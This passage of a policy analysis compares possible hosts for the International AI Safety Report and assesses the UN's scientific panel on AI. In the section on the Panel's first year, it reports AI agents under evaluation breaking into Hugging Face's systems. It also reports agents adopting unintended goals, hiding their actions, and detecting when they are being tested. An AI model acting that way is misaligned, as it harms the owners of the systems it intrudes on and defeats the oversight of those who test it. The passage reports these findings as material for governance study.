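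This example supports the reply less than it first seems to, because the researchers worked at an American university, used Google Translate, and found the weakness without needing help from South Africa. But finding out whether criminals in Durban use it, and how much it harms their victims, would take local police records and people who speak Zulu. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI adoption is still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Harm there may be rare so far, or it may be common and unrecorded, and a writing team in Europe can't easily tell which.

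These governments will also have to act on the findings. A country that builds no AI still has to protect its power grid from AI-assisted hackers and its laboratories from theft. Its officials are more likely to know about the report if one of their own scientists worked on it. There is also no obvious shortage of candidates. The United Nations says the UN Panel's 40 places drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries.

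The objection applies much more to formal votes than to contributing evidence, reviewing or writing. Adding a reviewer in Nairobi takes a few emails and perhaps a fee, but giving another government a veto over the budget could stop a whole edition from being published. The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, which coordinates research there, makes a similar distinction. Its full members pay for the work and set its direction, while countries with less developed research programmes can join as associates without a vote. A host for the AI report could copy this, but it should probably drop the link between paying and voting, or the richest countries would again control the report.

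### Risks alone, or benefits and access too

Countries also disagree about what the report should assess. Many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. Pouget and colleagues expect low-income countries to take this view, as well as China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. To such governments, a report on risks alone can look like an attempt to set the world's priorities. If the report also covered benefits, Britain and the United States might complain that this diluted its focus on risks.

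Digital Watch reports that China told the General Assembly the UN's AI panel should treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and that Iran said "the voice of developing countries must be heard". India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, titled his foreword to the second edition of the AI report "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

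Bengio's interim report and the first full edition each had a section of several pages on the global AI divide, the gap between the few countries that lead AI research and the rest. The second edition has no such section, although Vaishnaw's foreword raises the subject.

Bengio responds that the UN panel covers the wider questions, which is largely true. According to Xinhua, the panel's preliminary report has seven subject areas, including health, education, agriculture and the economy as well as security. A government that wants an assessment of benefits can find one there. But a small ministry may have only one AI specialist, who will choose the meeting that deals with the country's own priorities. The AI report could then lose the countries it has most trouble attracting.

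A partial answer would be to treat unequal access to AI as a source of risk. If banks in rich countries could buy the newest AI tools for finding flaws in their software and banks in poor countries couldn't, criminals would have a good reason to shift their attacks to the poorer countries' banks. Describing that danger would fit the report's present scope and be useful to an official in Nairobi or Dhaka. It wouldn't satisfy China's request for capacity-building, which means training and equipment.

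Other researchers are already preparing a Global South State of AI Safety Report, which Finlay wants linked with the existing assessments. If it appears regularly, a host could use it as evidence and recruit some of its writers. That would probably be quicker than getting several dozen governments to agree on a wider scope.

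## Where the criteria conflict

A host that does better on one criterion often does worse on another. For example, a host that invites twenty more countries to review a draft has more comments to address before the same deadline. Researchers who study scientific advice have described similar conflicts in fields such as fisheries and biodiversity, and some of the remedies they found would suit an AI report.

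### What makes scientific advice effective

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) argued that scientific work is more likely to influence decisions if it is credible, relevant (or "salient") and legitimate. Mitchell and colleagues later found the same three qualities in influential environmental assessments. Cash, Clark and colleagues had defined the terms in a 2002 working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. Information is credible if people think it meets scientific standards, salient if it bears on a choice they have to make, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and considered their concerns. Different audiences can judge the same report differently.

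The working paper covers groundwater in the American Great Plains, forecasts of El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts the weather), crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials decided what a model of the local aquifer should test, such as a limit on pumping. Scientists then built the model and had other scientists review it. In parts of Texas, local water managers also wanted to limit pumping, but without close ties to researchers they lacked evidence that would convince local people.

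*Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings, reports that the 2003 article draws on more than 30 case studies. That is a lot, but anyone who already knows that officials used a report will find it easy to call it relevant. The examples in the working paper are also mostly regional. A Nebraska farmer could meet the people who built the model, but few readers of an international report can meet the people who produced it.

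Cash and colleagues also concluded that advice tends to fail if it falls below some minimum on any one quality, however well it does on the other two. They said they had no formula for balancing the three.

In *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013) studied how these qualities conflict in practice. They held two workshops with 11 participants each and interviewed eight people, all scientists or policymakers who had worked on biodiversity advice. The participants told stories about why advice had succeeded or failed. The four main tensions were between working on advice and doing one's main job, between giving a clear message and fully describing the uncertainty, between answering quickly and checking thoroughly, and between answering governments' questions and raising new ones. Because the study drew on so few people from one field, it is better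 evidence that these conflicts occur than of how common they are.

The three qualities match the four criteria for a host only loosely, because the qualities describe how people see information, while the criteria describe an organisation.

| Quality of the advice | Closest criteria for a host | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Competence and independence | A competent host may still be unknown to its readers |
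| Salience | Competence, mainly speed | No criterion covers whether officials need the report |
| Legitimacy | Global inclusiveness and independence | Countries can take part and still find the process unfair |
| None | Robustness | Cash and colleagues don't treat survival as a separate quality |

### Inclusiveness against speed

A report with more contributors has more views to reconcile. The IPCC tried to cover a wide range of conflicting views in its 2000 report on future emissions and ended up with 40 scenarios. Sarkki and colleagues discuss a later study by Girod and others, who thought that fewer and simpler scenarios would be more relevant and credible but would leave out less typical views.

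Contributors also run out of time. An interviewee told Sarkki and colleagues that volunteers on the two-year UK National Ecosystem Assessment were exhausted after 13 months and "could not keep up the volunteer work". A researcher at a poorer university, with more teaching and fewer assistants, will probably drop out sooner. Inviting people from more countries may therefore achieve little unless the host pays them.

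A host with enough money can resolve much of this conflict. Twenty extra reviewers can read a draft in the same two weeks as everyone else. If each sends 50 comments and each comment takes ten minutes to answer, the host has about 167 hours of extra work, or roughly a week for four people. It can hire people to do that work, but extra staff won't solve the delay if every government must agree, because the report can't be published until the slowest one does.

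A host can also save time by learning well in advance when governments will make decisions. Participants in the biodiversity workshops also suggested showing officials early results, but Sarkki and colleagues warn that officials may commit themselves to a position on weak evidence. A host of the AI report that did this should clearly label the findings as early and tell the same officials if the findings change.

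The number of tasks matters as well as the number of people. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but he would not give it the added task of building scientific consensus, because the synthesis alone takes more than a hundred people many months.

### Independence from governments against their commitment

Governments can easily ignore a report they never asked for. In the mid-1990s, some of the world's best-known biodiversity scientists produced the Global Biodiversity Assessment, mainly for the countries that had joined the UN biodiversity convention. According to Cash and colleagues, these countries had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. An interviewee saw the same problem years later with the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, saying that governments could dismiss one of its assessments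 because "they did not ask for it".

Later biodiversity assessments moved closer to governments. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 had links to several treaties, and IPBES, the current biodiversity panel, has governments as members. The middle option also did well. Although governments didn't control the Millennium Assessment, policymakers took up its central idea of ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature. Pouget and colleagues give another example, the Stern Review of 2006 on the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned and the UN drew on without any formal arrangement.

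Close ties to governments can also distort a report, even if governments can't edit it. A scientist who worked on the third Global Biodiversity Outlook told Sarkki and colleagues that its summary left out the uncertainties in its extinction scenarios, which the scientists considered one of their main findings. The interviewee thought policymakers had wanted strong messages. But a policymaker in the same study called the idea that officials can't handle ambiguity "completely wrong", and said that officials can only obey or ignore absolute claims. A host could therefore insist that every summary include the range of estimates, and might lose fewer readers than it fears.

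A reasonable compromise for the AI report would be for governments to formally request it at the start and, at the end, give it the kind of acknowledgement that the UN's committee on atomic radiation gets. Governments could still disown the report more easily than a text they had negotiated, but Sarkki and colleagues point out that informal arrangements give authors more room to explore risky subjects because governments can distance themselves from the results.

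### Independence from companies against access to their data

A company that shares confidential data has a good reason to ask what the recipient will publish. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR disclosed that OpenAI had required the right to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that the other reports on its website were not subject to this requirement. Readers learned more about the model than they otherwise would have, but they had to trust that OpenAI's approval hadn't affected the conclusions.

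Even accurate data can mislead if only some of the people involved supply it. Before the collapse of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, Canadian scientists used catch figures from the offshore fleet to estimate how many fish were left. The offshore fleet maintained that the stock was healthy. Inshore fishermen were catching less and less, but the scientists had no comparable way to include this in their estimates, according to Cash and colleagues. An AI report with detailed figures from three cooperative companies could similarly miss problems at their competitors, or problems that users notice first.

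A trusted intermediary between the companies and the writers would help with confidentiality, but a company could still refuse to share its data. The host also needs terms that limit what a company can ask for in return. A company might get ten working days to correct facts and identify trade secrets, with no right to comment on the conclusions. If it withdrew its data afterwards, the report could name the company and the kind of data withdrawn. Some companies would refuse these terms, and the report would have to do without their data.

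Participants in the biodiversity study noted that a small group can work together more openly under confidentiality rules, but that people outside the group then trust the result less. The host can reduce this problem by publishing its agreements with companies, even where it can't publish the data.

### Wide membership: more funders and more disputes

A host with many paying members can withstand the loss of one, but if decisions must be unanimous, any member can block them. As membership grows, the risk of a blocked decision can quickly outweigh the added financial security. Suppose that members pay equal amounts and that each has a 1% chance of blocking a particular decision, independently of the others. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of members.

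| Members | Income lost if one leaves | Chance that nobody blocks the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 38, as in the OECD | 2.6% | 68% |
| 195, as in the IPCC | 0.5% | 14% |

Expanding from five members to ten halves the income lost when one member leaves and barely affects the chance of agreement. Expanding from 38 to 195 reduces that loss by only another 2% of total income and makes agreement unlikely. Real members pay very different amounts and tend to object in groups, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, most of the financial benefit of a wide membership comes from the first ten or so substantial funders.

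The voting rule can soften the conflict. More than 180 countries belong to the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, but they share 32 seats on its council. The council aims for consensus, but if it can't reach one, a decision can pass with the support of 60% of the member countries and of donors who have given 60% of the money. One small country can't stop the work under this rule, and neither rich nor poor countries can run the organisation alone.

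A rule like this doesn't protect the host if a large funder loses the vote and then leaves, so the host would still need reserves and a notice period. It could also accept money from countries that don't want a vote, although few governments are likely to give much on those terms.

### A small group of allies against the inclusion of China

Governments that already trust one another can agree on a budget and share sensitive information more easily. The international network of AI safety institutes has had this advantage. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists its members as the European AI Office and institutes from nine countries, which include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya but not China.

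Leaving China out weakens competence as well as inclusiveness. The same paper suggests judging which countries lead in AI by factors such as technical capabilities, the concentration of experts and legal authority over leading developers. Legal authority matters a lot for access to data, because no government in the network can require a developer in Beijing to hand over its test results.

Excluded countries may also take the subject to another forum. Pouget and colleagues cite recent talks on a global tax treaty as a case where the OECD struggled to bring in non-member countries. In late 2023 African governments won a vote in the UN General Assembly to start tax negotiations there, though most rich countries opposed it. If China or India did something similar with AI risks, governments could have to choose between rival accounts of the evidence.

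One way round this is to make scientific organisations the members instead of governments. In 1972, scientific organisations from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna to study problems such as energy and pollution. When the Reagan administration stopped its support in the early 1980s, the US National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership, but another American academy took its place, so American scientists could still take part without their government. It's less clear that this would work for advanced AI, where a technical finding may have immediate military or commercial value.

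A host could also share the work with an institution in the country it can't admit as a member. Cash and colleagues report that a New York institute that produced El Niño forecasts struggled in southern Africa because it was foreign. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a more successful arrangement, in which centres for using satellite data gained legitimacy from being inside respected regional institutions and credibility from working with leading scientists. Similarly, a Chinese university could organise reviews and collect Chinese-language evidence for the AI report. But China's government would still have no say over the host, and might not accept this arrangement.

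### Unavoidable conflicts and bad design

Sarkki and colleagues distinguish fundamental conflicts, which nothing can resolve, from those that depend on resources or circumstances, or that change over time. They conclude that most are not fundamental. A government assessing a prospective host can ask whether a conflict would persist if the budget doubled, and then whether it would persist under different rules.

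More money would remove much of the conflict between inclusiveness and speed, and better voting rules would remove much of the trouble with a wide membership. The other three conflicts are harder to resolve, because companies own data the host needs, governments care more about texts they have negotiated, and the United States and China don't trust each other. A host can reduce the damage from these conflicts, but a candidate that claims to have solved them probably hasn't thought about them enough.

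A host can allow outside influence at one stage of the work and prevent it at another, and bad design often comes from treating influence as all or nothing. In Nebraska's aquifer project, farmers could ask what would happen if they switched from corn to wheat, but they couldn't change the answer. Cash and colleagues call this a "selectively permeable boundary". For the AI report, this would mean that governments set questions and the writers answer them without government editing.

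This is a good rule, but whoever chooses the questions can avoid unwelcome answers. A government that hopes to sell AI systems abroad might prefer that nobody ask how often those systems fail. The host should therefore let governments add questions but not remove them, and let the writers raise subjects that no government has mentioned. To keep the report to a manageable length, the host could limit each government to one question per edition and combine questions that overlap.

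The writers' freedom matters because governments can only ask about risks they have heard of. Participants in the biodiversity workshops wanted some research to look beyond immediate policy needs for the same reason. New AI capabilities can appear between two editions, so a report that only answered governments' questions would often miss the most urgent risk.

### Problems with the list of criteria

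The four criteria also overlap. UNESCO defied its largest funder and lost the money, so it was independent but not robust. Canada's fisheries scientists had almost the reverse problem. Their advisory committee had a home in the fisheries department, but inshore fishermen thought the department's politics affected its advice. Canada later made the process more open to outsiders, and early interviews suggested this had improved trust in the results.

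The same fact can easily be counted twice. Pouget and colleagues mention the International Science Council's reliance on outside funders under both independence and robustness, and do the same with the OECD's need for agreement among its member governments. A candidate with one dominant funder could lose marks twice for a single weakness. It makes sense to keep both criteria but use different evidence for each. A government could judge independence by who can change the text and how past disputes over findings ended, and judge robustness by reserves, notice periods and budget rules.

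Vague wording is another difficulty. *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces* (Heink, Marquard and colleagues, 2015) calls these three older qualities "hazy" and notes that they have a variety of meanings. The host criteria can be criticised for the same reason. Two governments could agree that a host must be independent while one means independent of the US government and the other means independent of AI companies.

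The most obvious omission is whether policymakers will use the report. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy* draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in the urban water sector. It argues that the three qualities in its title mainly reflect what scientists value, and proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Diplomats may have different needs than city water officials, but timing and accessibility would presumably matter to both. The host criteria cover timing only indirectly and don't mention accessibility.

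Uptake would be a poor criterion if it meant only counting the decisions that follow a report. Pouget and colleagues describe the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research's findings on the region's climate as robust, yet governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002. Those decisions need consensus among governments with fishing interests, so a different host for the science might not have sped them up. Governments can also use advice badly. When fisheries scientists offered a range of options, policymakers often chose the most optimistic one or went beyond it, which harmed both fish stocks and the scientists' credibility.

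It would be fairer to judge what the host itself does to make the report useful, including whether it knows which officials will need the findings and when, and whether it can explain the findings in a page. One participant in the biodiversity workshops recalled that years of Antarctic research had led to little action until "a nice picture from the sea bottom" helped to settle a decision. These skills are part of producing the report well, so they could go under competence without a fifth criterion.

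The list also leaves out accountability for errors. After the mistake about Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC adopted a written procedure in 2011 for dealing with possible errors in published reports. An AI host would need a faster procedure, because a wrong figure in an annual report could mislead governments for most of the report's useful life. But any candidate can adopt a corrections procedure, so governments could require one from whichever host they choose, rather than use it to compare candidates. Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, propose a related addition that emphasises how advice changes over time. A new host has no earlier editions to learn from, but it could show how it has responded to mistakes in its other work.

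Somebody also has to be able to hold the host to its promises. If only governments can do so, they gain another way to pressure the writers, and if nobody can, the host may ignore justified complaints. The manager of a Nebraska water district must follow state regulations and also answers to a locally elected board, which can dismiss him or her. Cash and colleagues think answering to both sides helps such intermediaries earn the trust of both. The AI report's host could answer to governments for its spending and deadlines, and to a group of outside scientists for correcting its errors.

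## The United Nations as host, and the case for two reports

Pouget and colleagues published their criteria in August 2024, while UN members were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that seemed likely to include a scientific panel on AI. They assumed the UN would assess AI in some form and recommended that it share the work with another organisation, so that governments would get two reports written under different rules. The UN then set up a panel quite unlike the one they had in mind, and its first year is a partial test of their argument.

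### The 2024 proposal

Pouget and colleagues thought that no single report could both address every country's concerns and keep up with the newest systems.

Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN take on the first task, a report every few years that would cover benefits as well as risks and involve governments in the drafting, much as the IPCC does. Working groups would cover separate subjects, each with help from an outside organisation with expertise in that subject. The process would be slow and would somewhat reduce scientific independence. They thought it worthwhile because the people who negotiated the text would also work on AI policy at home and in other international talks. But they admitted that the plan might be too ambitious, since later bodies modelled on the IPCC have had less influence.

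The second report would be the yearly, scientist-led assessment of advanced AI that the four criteria were written for. Because governments would not help draft it, the writers could include forecasts and scenarios, which delegates would probably fight over because nobody can yet prove them right or wrong. The UN would use this report as one of its sources.

Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against producing its own scientist-led technical report. Such a report would have to cover so many other topics that it might include too little about the most advanced systems, and it would lose the political benefit of having governments help write it.

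They had three reasons for housing the second report outside the UN. The UN had no staff with the UK institute's technical knowledge and would find it hard to recruit any. Its broad remit would pull money and attention towards other AI issues. And if it ran both reports, arguments over the political one could spill into the scientific one. For instance, a delegation that disliked a scientific finding about its country's AI companies could hold up part of the negotiated political text until somebody softened the finding.

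They also conceded that if the world could have only one process, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable choice. They didn't explain why, but the likely reason is that no other candidate includes nearly every country. The concession matters more now than it did in 2024, because the UN's panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, while the International AI Safety Report depends on a British promise without an end date.

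### Two precedents

The paper's model for a scientific report inside the UN is the committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when many governments were worried about fallout from nuclear tests. The Assembly decides which countries belong, and each one sends its own scientists. The scientists, supported by a small secretariat in Vienna, review published research and government data and report directly to the Assembly.

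UNSCEAR has kept its scientific reputation for seventy years without giving governments a vote on its findings, which is good evidence that the UN can host independent science. Its speed is less encouraging. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, UNSCEAR took until October 2013 to report its main findings to the Assembly and until the following April to publish the full scientific account. The International AI Safety Report published an interim report, two full editions and two updates in less time.

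The Stern Review is the paper's example of a report that influenced the UN without any formal tie. In 2005 the British government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to study the economics of climate change, and he published his review about fifteen months later. He concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. Other economists, notably William Nordhaus, objected that his conclusion depended heavily on the weight he gave to people in the distant future. The UN used the review anyway, and Pouget and colleagues think both gained credibility as a result.

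Stern's review is a single famous success, so it doesn't show how often this approach works. The biodiversity assessment of the 1990s also had well-known scientists and no formal tie to governments, and governments ignored it. Stern's review had a finance ministry's backing and one striking comparison at its centre, and an annual report on AI risks may have neither.

### What the General Assembly created

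The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets the rules for the UN Panel. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it must produce one report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which should be relevant to policy without recommending any. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes when it thinks they are necessary. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

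The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs can update the Assembly and hear delegates' opinions up to twice a year, but the resolution gives delegates no power to edit or approve the text.

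So the UN chose roughly the design that Pouget and colleagues had advised against, a broad report that scientists write alone. It also asked for a report every year, while Pouget and colleagues had expected a cycle of several years.

### The vote and the two leading countries

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. The American delegation could have asked for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that it did so that same morning on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

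By the time the Assembly appointed the members, on 12 February 2026, the American position had hardened. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. More than a third of the UN's 193 members didn't vote, so support was broad but not nearly unanimous.

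China supports the Panel but wants it to concentrate on capacity-building. The Group of 77, a group of developing countries with which China often acts, stressed its members' fair inclusion in decisions about AI. A majority friendly to the Panel could therefore gradually shift its focus from the risks of advanced AI to training, equipment and access, while the American government might try to weaken it from outside.

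The British delegate asked the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures. The Panel has only partly done so. Its first report stated that the text represented a broad consensus and that no member had to endorse every point. The Panel's account of how it worked mentions a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones, but gives no rules for choosing sources or recording dissent. The published text of the 2024 interim report on AI safety included Ireland's objection to its tone, but such an objection would have had no obvious place in the Panel's report.

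### Staff, money and conflicts of interest

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 secretariat members from seven UN bodies. Nine, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, belong to the UN's office for digital technologies. Three editors and drafters come from the UN University. The other nine are rapporteurs from agencies including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN human rights office.

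That is more people than the fourteen named for the second International AI Safety Report, but the rapporteurs' expertise is in subjects such as education, telecommunications and human rights, which suits a broad report. None of the seven bodies is known for testing advanced AI models, so the secretariat can't easily ask a colleague whether a company's result is plausible.

The editors and drafters answer to the Panel on the substance of the text, so their managers at the UN shouldn't be able to change a finding. The published rule doesn't mention the rapporteurs, although their agencies run AI programmes and may care how the Panel describes them.

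Money is the weakest part of the arrangement. The resolution told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", at a time when the UN was already short of cash and cutting posts. It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, provided the contributions are public. The Panel's first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founder of eBay. The secretariat wrote that the Panel couldn't have done its work without them.

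The report names these donors but not how much each gave, and some of the contributions were in kind. If all four gave the same amount, the sum of their squared shares would be 0.25. If one gave 70% and the others 10% each, the sum would be 0.52, about as concentrated as having two equal donors. A government thinking of moving the AI report to the UN would need to know which case is closer to the actual split.

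The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and keep the information up to date if the Assembly appoints them. Members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, so they promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Guterres (2026), in *AI panel races against time*, told them at their first meeting that they were also independent of the UN.

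But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the interests that members must disclose. According to Minkara (2026), the members include people from the private sector and from government. The Panel's first report lists them by country, without their employers, so a reader can't tell from it who works for a company the Panel is assessing. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee partly because of such an interest, saying he had links to a leading state-owned bank.

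### The Panel's first year

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 139 days after the Assembly appointed its members and just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report has 58 pages and 386 references. The Panel states that the report's main topic is general-purpose AI, although the report also covers subjects such as child safety and the economy.

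Much of it covers the same questions as the International AI Safety Report. The Panel found that capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, partly because developers design most of the safety tests for their own products and choose which results to share, and because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. The Panel also wrote that there are no reliable methods yet for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

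The Panel's first brief, published on 21 September, was narrower. It was about an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. OpenAI and METR had already published reports on it in August.

The brief identified three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel found that all three had been present together in a real system. One explanation was a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices. A more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. The Panel didn't predict a severe loss of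 control, but it warned against treating the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

The UN was also working on AI politically. On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres urged countries to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The organisers expected members of the Panel, Chinese experts and a senior American diplomat to attend (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). If the diplomat did attend, the US government's objection to the Panel evidently doesn't extend to every UN meeting on AI.

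The summit produced a call for more investment in AI capacity in the global South. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, so the summit was not going to decide which organisation should host the International AI Safety Report. But a common framework would need a regular, trusted account of the risks, and governments would probably ask the Panel for it first.

The first comprehensive report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in 2027 (United Nations (2026)). It will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

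### How the 2024 expectations have held up

Pouget and colleagues were too pessimistic about speed. The preliminary report took less than five months from the members' appointment, slightly less than the six months the AI report's interim version took in 2024. The full report should take about fifteen months, the same as the first full AI report. A fairer count would add the five and a half months the UN spent choosing the members, but an existing panel doesn't have to repeat that every year. The brief on Hugging Face came about ten weeks after the break-in.

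Their fear that a broad UN report would neglect advanced AI hasn't come true so far either. The Panel chose loss of control for its first brief, though it could have chosen farming or education. That may be partly because of its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the timing of the break-in, so a different co-chair in a quieter year might choose differently.

The worry about political spillover mostly no longer applies, because the UN didn't create a negotiated report that governments could delay and that could interfere with a scientific one. But this also loses a benefit of negotiation, since officials who took no part in the drafting have less reason to defend the findings.

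The expectation about technical depth has held up best. The second AI report is almost four times as long as the Panel's, covers only risks at the frontier and went through outside review. The Panel described its report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that most of this consultation is still to come.

How the two teams handled the same evidence is a better guide to quality than length. The Panel reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The October 2025 update to the AI report also covered the exam and warned that some of the exam's own answers were probably wrong. The Panel did not mention this when it reported the scores, although it discussed other weaknesses of AI tests elsewhere.

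The Panel's summary is also less careful than its chapters in places. It says that AI in automated laboratories has increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. The chapters claim only a more than tenfold increase in data throughput, the amount of data a laboratory produces in a given time. A laboratory can collect ten times as much data without finding useful materials ten times as fast. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for the United States.

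These are small errors in a report that 40 people wrote in about three months, and they don't affect its main warnings about safety. But many ministers will read only the summary, and a secretariat with more technical staff or more time might have caught the errors. Anyone who wants a firmer comparison could pick twenty claims at random from each report, trace them to their sources and count the mistakes, though nobody seems to have published such a check.

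Outside criticism has focused on politics. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the Panel warns about the power of a few companies while promoting a spread of AI that would depend on those companies' investment. McNeil also thinks that the Panel's claims to independence "require further substantiation". He objects mostly to the UN's wider approach and doesn't test the technical findings.

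The Panel does have strengths that the AI report lacks. It describes how safeguards may miss mobile-money fraud in an East African language, and warns that most research on AI and jobs comes from rich countries. A team of frontier AI specialists could easily overlook both points.

### One chair for both reports

Bengio has the final say over the text of the International AI Safety Report, but on the Panel he is one of 40 members and one of two co-chairs. He knows what each team is working on, and has already narrowed the Safety Report's scope, partly to avoid repeating the Panel's work. Coordinating the two organisations through a formal agreement would take more effort.

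However, two reports that reach the same conclusion will reassure a sceptical minister less if the same person led both. Anyone who thinks Bengio exaggerates the dangers can dismiss both. As the founder of LawZero, he also has a professional interest in how people build AI, and in the press release for the September brief he questioned how companies currently train AI agents. He may well be right, and he has no obvious financial stake in the answer, but the resolution's disclosure rules also cover professional interests.

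Bengio's time is a more immediate problem. The Panel's full report is due for the meeting in New York in May 2027. Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that Switzerland will host the next AI summit that June. Each full edition of the AI report has come out shortly before a summit. If the third follows that pattern, Bengio will have to finish two major reports within a few weeks of each other.

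Bengio's term on the Panel runs until February 2029, so changing his role on the AI report would be easier. Its host could appoint a new chair for the third edition and keep him as a senior adviser. The two reports would lose some coordination, but any agreement between them would be stronger evidence.

### Merging, linking or separating the reports

The case for a merger is stronger than it was in 2024. The Panel is quick, scientists control its text, and it already covers much of the same ground. With one report, companies would answer one set of questions, a small ministry would have only one document to read, and donors would pay for one secretariat instead of two.

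However, a merger would make coverage of advanced AI depend on the Panel alone. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. A majority could then shift the Panel towards capacity-building or decline to continue it, and there would be no separate report to cover advanced AI. The exclusion of military subjects would also become a bigger problem. The AI report can discuss how a government might use AI to attack another country's power grid, but the Panel would have to treat the subject cautiously or leave it out.

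Complete separation avoids these dangers. It might suit the American government, which could return to the AI report without appearing to accept the Panel. But the two teams would repeat each other's work. They might also publish conflicting figures without explaining the difference, and governments could then choose whichever they preferred.

Pouget and colleagues favour linking the two reports. The UN and the other host could sign a memorandum in which the UN publicly requests the yearly report as a source for its own. They could also give each other observer status, hold joint events and share some advisers. Pouget and colleagues warn against delaying one report for the other, or pressing the teams to make their findings match. They also warn the UN against relying on the outside report alone, since countries with no part in it might then reject the UN's report too.

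The AI report's team could send the Panel a near-final draft a few weeks before publication. The Panel would check it against evidence from countries that the AI report covers poorly, and use the findings that passed this check. Each team would keep its own publication date. If they disagreed about a risk, both would publish the disagreement and the evidence behind it, because a minister would learn more from that than from a compromise.

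It's less clear that the link needs a formal memorandum now. A public request from the UN would please many developing countries, but it would tie the AI report to a body that the American government has voted against. The two teams could start by sharing drafts and citing each other, and leave the memorandum until after the Assembly's review. If the AI report is good enough, the UN can use it without a memorandum, as it did with the Stern Review.

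### Rating the UN

Pouget and colleagues argued against the UN as host but didn't include it in their table of ratings. On their scale, the UN's record by the end of 2026 supports these ratings for hosting the report on advanced AI.

| Criterion | Rating | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Mixed | Staff who have tested advanced models, and a published budget |
| Independence | Mixed | Published interests, and a procedure for recording dissent |
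| Robustness | Mixed | A renewed mandate, and multi-year money from more donors |
| Global inclusiveness | Strong | Support from the American government |

On competence, the UN has now shown it can get dozens of experts from different countries to finish a report on time. Its technical staff and funding are much weaker, and it has no special access to company data. The Panel noted that even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share.

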